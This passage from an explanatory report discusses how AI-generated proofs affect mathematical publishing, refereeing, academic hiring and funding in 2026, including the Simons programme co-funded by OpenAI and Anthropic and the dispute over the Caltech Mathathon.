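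Some of his correspondents refused to name the model. Guo would allow this, because he thinks a statement should describe what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, not advertise a product. AI companies do benefit from the publicity, but the name is also useful to readers, because a theorem that a free model can prove in ten minutes is different from one that needed an unreleased system. De Bie also wants authors to declare any money or early access they received from AI companies, which addresses the suspicion of advertising more directly than leaving out the name.

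Max Lieblich of the University of Washington objects to the whole idea of disclosing AI use because, according to Torres, he thinks the word "disclose" implies that it is shameful. He would credit a model as he would a person, with co-authorship for a substantial contribution and an acknowledgement for a small one. STOC and most publishers would reject the co-authorship. The acknowledgement would give readers much the same information as an AI statement, and its friendlier name might well encourage more honest answers.

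Honest AI statements will be harder to get once they affect careers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects authors to word disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, if committees use them to judge people.

### Formal proofs, AI referees and better explanations

A journal could shift the work of checking back to authors by requiring a Lean proof with every paper. Lean's kernel would then check in minutes a proof that takes a referee months, and the referee would only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This requirement would have exposed the empty proofs at SODA immediately.

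A Lean requirement would also exclude much of mathematics, because mathlib still lacks the definitions that many fields need, and authors would have to pay for the computing. Even OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for fewer than half of its October results. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people translating theorems into it incorrectly, and expects them to take time to get better at it. The Harvard group wants formal proof to supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries, which seems right for now. Requiring Lean would also do little to limit the number of papers, since a model can prove any number of theorems that nobody wants to read.

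AI referees could help with ordinary papers sooner. STOC offered authors an optional automated review for its 2026 edition and promised not to store the papers or train models on them. Fortnow says recent models have become much better at checking proofs with the right prompts, which would free committee members to consider whether a paper is worth accepting.

Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes how he checks AI-generated arguments in his own research at Université Paris Cité. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find errors in it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as a vote, because their errors are not independent. Suppose that each of three models misses one mistake in five. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same mistake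 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same mistakes, that figure is 20 per cent, and the second and third models catch nothing that the first missed.

Authors can also run the same models before they submit, and could revise a paper until the models flagged no more problems, whether or not they had fixed the proof. The people who planned to train their model on SODA's reviews had to wait months for a few comments, while an AI referee could give them thousands in a day.

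Many mathematicians would rather change what papers get credit for. The Harvard group wants to move away from valuing the first proof of a result most highly, particularly when AI can produce one with little work, and to give more credit for explanations, including readable versions of verified AI proofs. It also recommends that authors who use a theorem cite the account that helps readers most, so people who write good explanations would earn citations too. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, likewise makes digesting and explaining results central to mathematics now that proofs are plentiful.

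STOC's call for papers gives substantial weight to clear writing and tells authors to present their main ideas within the first 10 to 12 pages, in terms that theorists outside the speciality can follow. The committee may reject a paper without a full review if reviewers would have to work out the main ideas for themselves. This helps readers, but the opening pages are also the easiest part to fake, as the paper that fooled SODA's experts showed.

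Models can also write good explanations. Gasarch reports that most of OpenAI's October papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. One of them contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Fortnow asked Claude for a better version of that paper and got it, and Gasarch wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same. A journal can reasonably prefer the clearer paper whoever wrote it, because its readers benefit either way, but clear writing no longer shows that the author understands the proof.

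Other proposals would move AI-generated results out of the journals, at least at first. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes an open site that Trombetti has been building with colleagues, where mathematicians could discuss, correct and eventually validate such results. It would spare journals some work, but somebody would still have to read the proofs, and experts have little reason to volunteer for dull ones. Omer Reingold of Stanford doubts that changes like these will be enough. His *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026) compares mathematicians' reactions to AI with the stages of grief. He supports fixing the publication system, but calls it "bargaining" to hope that slightly different rules will let everyone go on working much as before.

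### Hiring without counting papers

Universities cannot put off hiring until publishing stabilizes, because a department that leaves a post empty this year may lose it. Fortnow quotes an old joke that "Deans can't read but they can count", and admits that computer scientists often count papers too. When he chaired a department, he asked each candidate to submit one paper for the committee to read, but he isn't sure the committee always read it. Recommendation letters are also becoming less useful, since AI seems to write many of them.

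A group of theory faculty has proposed two rules for hiring, and Fortnow reproduces them with approval. Hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example through a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or longer interviews about the mathematics.

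The limit directly addresses Harlev's prisoner's dilemma. Once a candidate has three good papers, a fourth adds nothing unless it is better than one of them, so the candidate has more reason to spend three weeks improving a proof. A candidate could still generate thirty papers and pick the best three, so the committee has to question the candidate. It can ask why a step works and what happens if an assumption fails, which STOC's reviewers can't do with a video.

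Huiberts argues in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that Europe already has a working version of this. German and Dutch funding agencies judge candidates' records on a few selected papers, and the European Research Council considers up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on asked for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. European experience shows that committees can judge candidates without counting their papers. It is less informative about whether they can recognise a paper that the candidate doesn't understand, because until recently few candidates had one.

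The cut-off date favours older candidates. Someone with twenty papers from before July 2026 can submit them all and add three more, while a student who starts publishing in 2027 can never submit more than three. This may be a fair way to weigh evidence, since the earlier papers are more likely to be the candidate's own work, but it makes newcomers rely heavily on the interview.

Software companies have long asked programmers to solve problems and explain their code in interviews, and hardly any would hire someone for the number of lines they had written. But departments will probably have time to interview only a shortlist, which they still need some way to choose. Fortnow suggests that AI could read every application and even conduct a first interview to check how well candidates understand their research, but he suspects that departments would be queasy about this.

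The Harvard group would broaden the evidence instead. It suggests that applicants might submit explanatory videos or writing samples for different audiences, and that committees should explicitly credit work such as formalization, posing new questions and maintaining shared projects. Harlev wants departments to state in this year's job advertisements whatever they decide to value, without waiting for the whole profession to agree. The Harvard group adds that, for now, departments might also let candidates omit future research plans from their applications.

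## The Simons programme and the Caltech Mathathon: who pays for mathematics and on what terms

Experts spend time questioning candidates at a blackboard and checking and explaining the proofs that models produce, and somebody has to pay for that time. On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation, a private funder in New York that has supported mathematics for decades, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians deal with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models produced much of the new work, are paying part of the cost.

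### The Simons programme

Simons Foundation (2026) describes the programme as a set of initiatives to help mathematicians through the rapid rise of AI in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the programme will pay for workshops, conferences and other activities where mathematicians can assess AI-assisted results, compare how they use AI and develop standards for reviewing such work. Researchers send proposals to the foundation, which oversees the awards. Recipients also get AI tools and computing from the two companies. Separately, Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) invited institutes to apply for grants by 1 December.

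Part of the $15 million is computing and model access rather than cash. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised $5 million, with models and computing on top, while Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude. That would leave about $5 million for the foundation to contribute. Credits are less flexible than cash because researchers can spend them only on the models of the company that gave them.

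If a year of a mathematician's time costs $150,000, the 31 years of work needed to rewrite OpenAI's October papers would cost about $4.7 million, slightly less than OpenAI's pledge. But a workshop lasts a week, and most of this work takes months. For now, volunteers are doing it in the repository that Tao announced. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) also asked for people to review the changes. A grant to a group like this would suit the programme's aims.

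Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) treats the pledge as an attempt to calm angry mathematicians. It quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which later objected to the Riemann proof, as saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The complaint is fair as applied to the papers, but it is also a reason for the companies to pay for the work they have created.

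Torres raises the more difficult problem that OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund the standards meant to govern their own tools. A workshop might consider, for example, whether a company should have to publish a readable paper with full references before it announces a result. OpenAI, which would have helped pay for the workshop, would lose time and publicity under such a rule.

The foundation's control over the awards is a partial safeguard, and First Proof's June test is an encouraging precedent. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for the test, along with three academic institutes and several foundations. The organisers still published the modest score of OpenAI's model. But First Proof's referees were marking anonymous answers to fixed questions. People who write standards have much more freedom, and those hoping for another grant may choose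 rules that the companies can easily meet, even if no one asks them to. The foundation could reduce this risk by paying for all the standards work from its own share and using the companies' money for everything else.

### The Mathathon

A month earlier, both companies had stopped sponsoring a student contest. *Transformation*, a column in *Quanta Magazine*, which the Simons Foundation supports, describes how the contest began. In August, Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), suggested that he and some friends lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of about $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI then matched it.

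The students planned an event for a hundred teams, which works out at $20,000 in credits per team. On their website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), they offered prizes for the most promising and best-explained results, and more prizes after mathematicians had time to verify the results. Teams would also have to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the teams understood their own work. This requirement was stricter than STOC's video rule.

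On 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, a group of mathematicians published the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which asked the organisers to cancel the event. Tasmin Chu, a Caltech doctoral student, drafted the letter, and about 2,000 mathematicians signed it, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze.

The signatories expected AI companies to take the credit for the students' efforts, while other mathematicians spent weeks checking hasty results without pay or recognition. Undergraduates might lack the expertise to check their own proofs, and the rules did not require teams to post their work on arXiv. The letter also warned that taking part could damage young mathematicians' reputations. It made a good point about unpaid checking, which SODA's reviewers could confirm. But it also called the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than people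 "empirically dubious", and within three months models had helped to settle hundreds of open questions, including the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI withdrew the next day. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), Dan Roberts, who leads research at OpenAI, said the company recognised that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was disruptive and wanted more contact with mathematicians. The organisers, many of them undergraduates, replied to the letter that they had not meant to cause such a stir and had wanted to keep young people enthusiastic and hopeful at a confusing time. Anthropic and the organisers also soon agreed to part ways.

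Meanwhile Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, had persuaded organisers and signatories to talk to each other. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results, and the students agreed. By late September the two sides had issued a joint statement. The Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, a nonprofit that Tao leads, and XTX Markets, a trading firm, provided money and practical help in place of the AI companies.

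Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, began listing theorems whose known proofs are long and hard to understand. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's theorem about finite groups with an odd number of elements, whose proof runs to more than 250 pages and fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Gonthier and his colleagues formalized the theorem in Coq in 2012, so nobody needs a new proof to be sure it is true. But a team that found a much shorter proof would help people understand the theorem, and the letter's signatories said that such understanding was the purpose of mathematics.

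The new aim also removes most of the competition to be first. Nobody loses priority over a theorem from 1963, and a company gains less publicity from a clearer proof of it than from solving a famous problem. The results may be harder to judge, though. Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a conjecture is still open, but they may disagree about whether a 60-page proof with a difficult new idea is better than a 250-page proof without one.

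The organisers moved the contest from October to mid-November. It still lasts 40 hours, but some teams then get two months to revise and write up their results with mentors, so finished papers are not due until January 2027. The extra time answers the complaint that 40 hours is too short to understand a problem and explain its solution, and the mentors do some of the checking that strangers would otherwise have to do. About 2,000 people had applied to take part or to judge, roughly as many as had signed the letter against the event.

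### Who can use the best models

The letter also argued that mathematics could never give every researcher $20,000 in credits to prove a result. Most results need far less, judging by First Proof and OpenAI's October release. A mathematician with an ordinary grant can afford to prove lemmas with AI, but could not compete with a company willing to spend millions of dollars on a problem, as OpenAI did on Navier–Stokes.

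Money cannot buy access to an unreleased model or result. OpenAI asked certain scientists to lead work on a result it had not yet released. In an October statement that theHigherGeometer quotes, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said that understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean proof, and the group replied that the proof was complete, so there was no scientific reason to wait any longer.

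Even with paid access, mathematicians depend on the companies. Silicon Reckoner compares the companies' models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose code is free for non-commercial use. Biologists can presumably run AlphaFold on their own computers, whereas mathematicians have to send their work to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. After the argument over Buckmaster's data, some may hesitate. Open-weight models would solve this problem, but Kimi K3's failure in First Proof's October test suggests they are not yet good enough.

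### What other funders pay for

Several other programmes already supported AI in mathematics or the sciences around it, and more began in 2026.

| Programme | Sum | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Math Fund | $18 million for 29 teams | Software tools and datasets |
| Simons programme with OpenAI and Anthropic | $15 million, including computing | Workshops, review standards and access to models |
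| Simons grants for using Empire AI | $6 million over two years | Research that needs a supercomputer |
| New York research posts | $70 million for 120 posts | People, across the sciences |

XTX Markets, which helped to rescue the Mathathon, also pays for the AI for Math Fund, together with the US organisation Renaissance Philanthropy. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) says the fund supports open-source tools, better datasets for training AI, and wider access to advanced systems. According to UCLA Computer Science, grants are worth up to $1 million, and one funds new proof-search methods. Another went to a team including Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof. MIT News describes that project, which includes mathlib, as an effort to improve automated theorem proving.

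Empire AI is a computing centre that universities and research institutes in New York State share. University at Albany's *Simons Foundation* says that mathematics is eligible and that each award will be $500,000 or $1 million. The Simons Foundation's *Utilizing the Full Power of Empire AI Request for Applications* sets the total at $6 million, enough for six to twelve projects. The posts in the last row cost far more in total. Each costs about $580,000, nearly as much as an average AI for Math grant. The Simons Foundation announced them in November as a philanthropic effort to advance scientific discovery with AI.

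The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded institutions. CPS-VO's *New NSF-Funded Institute at Carnegie Mellon to Advance AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery* describes the institute that Avigad directs as a three-year pilot with extra support from the Simons Foundation, and one of six NSF mathematics institutes. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes a week-long workshop that Avigad's institute ran with an older one in Berkeley in October 2025, where mathematicians formalized material on partial differential equations, which include the Navier–Stokes equations, in Lean. The NSF also offers grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for research on the mathematical foundations of AI, according to Grantable's *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. Those grants pay mathematicians to explain how AI works, which may keep some of them employed but does not help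 them deal with the large number of AI-generated proofs.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a more ambitious aim for its expMath programme, which the Mathathon's first website listed as a supporter. The agency wants an AI co-author that can propose useful abstractions as well as prove things about them, which would be a theory machine in Sanderson's terms.

In Britain, the research council EPSRC funded Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but Claude finished a formalization first. The public money was still useful because the project was also adding carefully designed definitions to mathlib, which other people can use for different theorems. Nobody is likely to build much on the code Claude wrote for a single result.

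Formal libraries are a good use of public and charitable money because everyone benefits from them, but no company gains much from tidying up definitions that its competitors will also use. Anthropic's Riemann proof, for example, depended on mathlib. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) notes that a nonprofit develops Lean itself. The Simons Foundation has helped to pay for that work.

### If theorems become cheap

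A hundred thousand dollars pays for roughly one doctoral student for a year at an American university. The same money might buy between nine and ninety theorems at the cost of OpenAI's October results, including failures. A government that supports mathematics only to get theorems could reasonably conclude that it should pay for fewer mathematicians.

Simons Foundation's *Letter from the President* (June 2026) gives two reasons for supporting mathematics: it provides new tools for understanding nature, and exploring mathematical ideas enriches people's lives. If AI makes theorems easy to produce, the first reason becomes weaker, because a physicist who needs a theorem may be able to get it from a model. The second reason still holds, because people have to read a proof for it to enrich their lives, but a finance ministry is more likely to be persuaded by the first.

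Sanderson sees a related danger that outsiders may believe proof machines make mathematicians obsolete, while mathematicians think this misunderstands what they contribute. A funder could help correct this by paying for the kind of explanations Sanderson wants rewarded. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is one result that needs explaining. 凤凰网 reports that Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, gave up on it within the first few pages.

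But explanations may get cheaper too. Claude has already written a clearer version of one of OpenAI's papers, and the next model will probably do it better. A funder who pays only for written explanations could face the same question again in two years. Paying people to learn the new mathematics and teach it would be safer, because their knowledge is useful even if AI writes the textbooks.

The argument for funding computing is that mathematicians without it will fall behind those who have it, and that a small grant can now achieve a lot. But prices are falling fast, as First Proof's two tests showed, so a funder that prepays for several years of credits will probably waste much of the money. More computing also produces more proofs for experts to read, when their time is already scarce. Small annual grants that researchers can spend on any company's model would avoid the worst of these problems,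 and would give the companies less influence than donated credits do.

Judging by US payroll figures, employers of programmers seem to have moved money from junior staff towards computing. If funders of mathematics did the same, they would support established mathematicians with large computing budgets and cut places for students. A software company can do this for a while because it can hire experienced people whom other companies have trained. Mathematics has no outside supply of trained people, so if its funders stop paying for beginners, in twenty years few people will be able to read the proofs.
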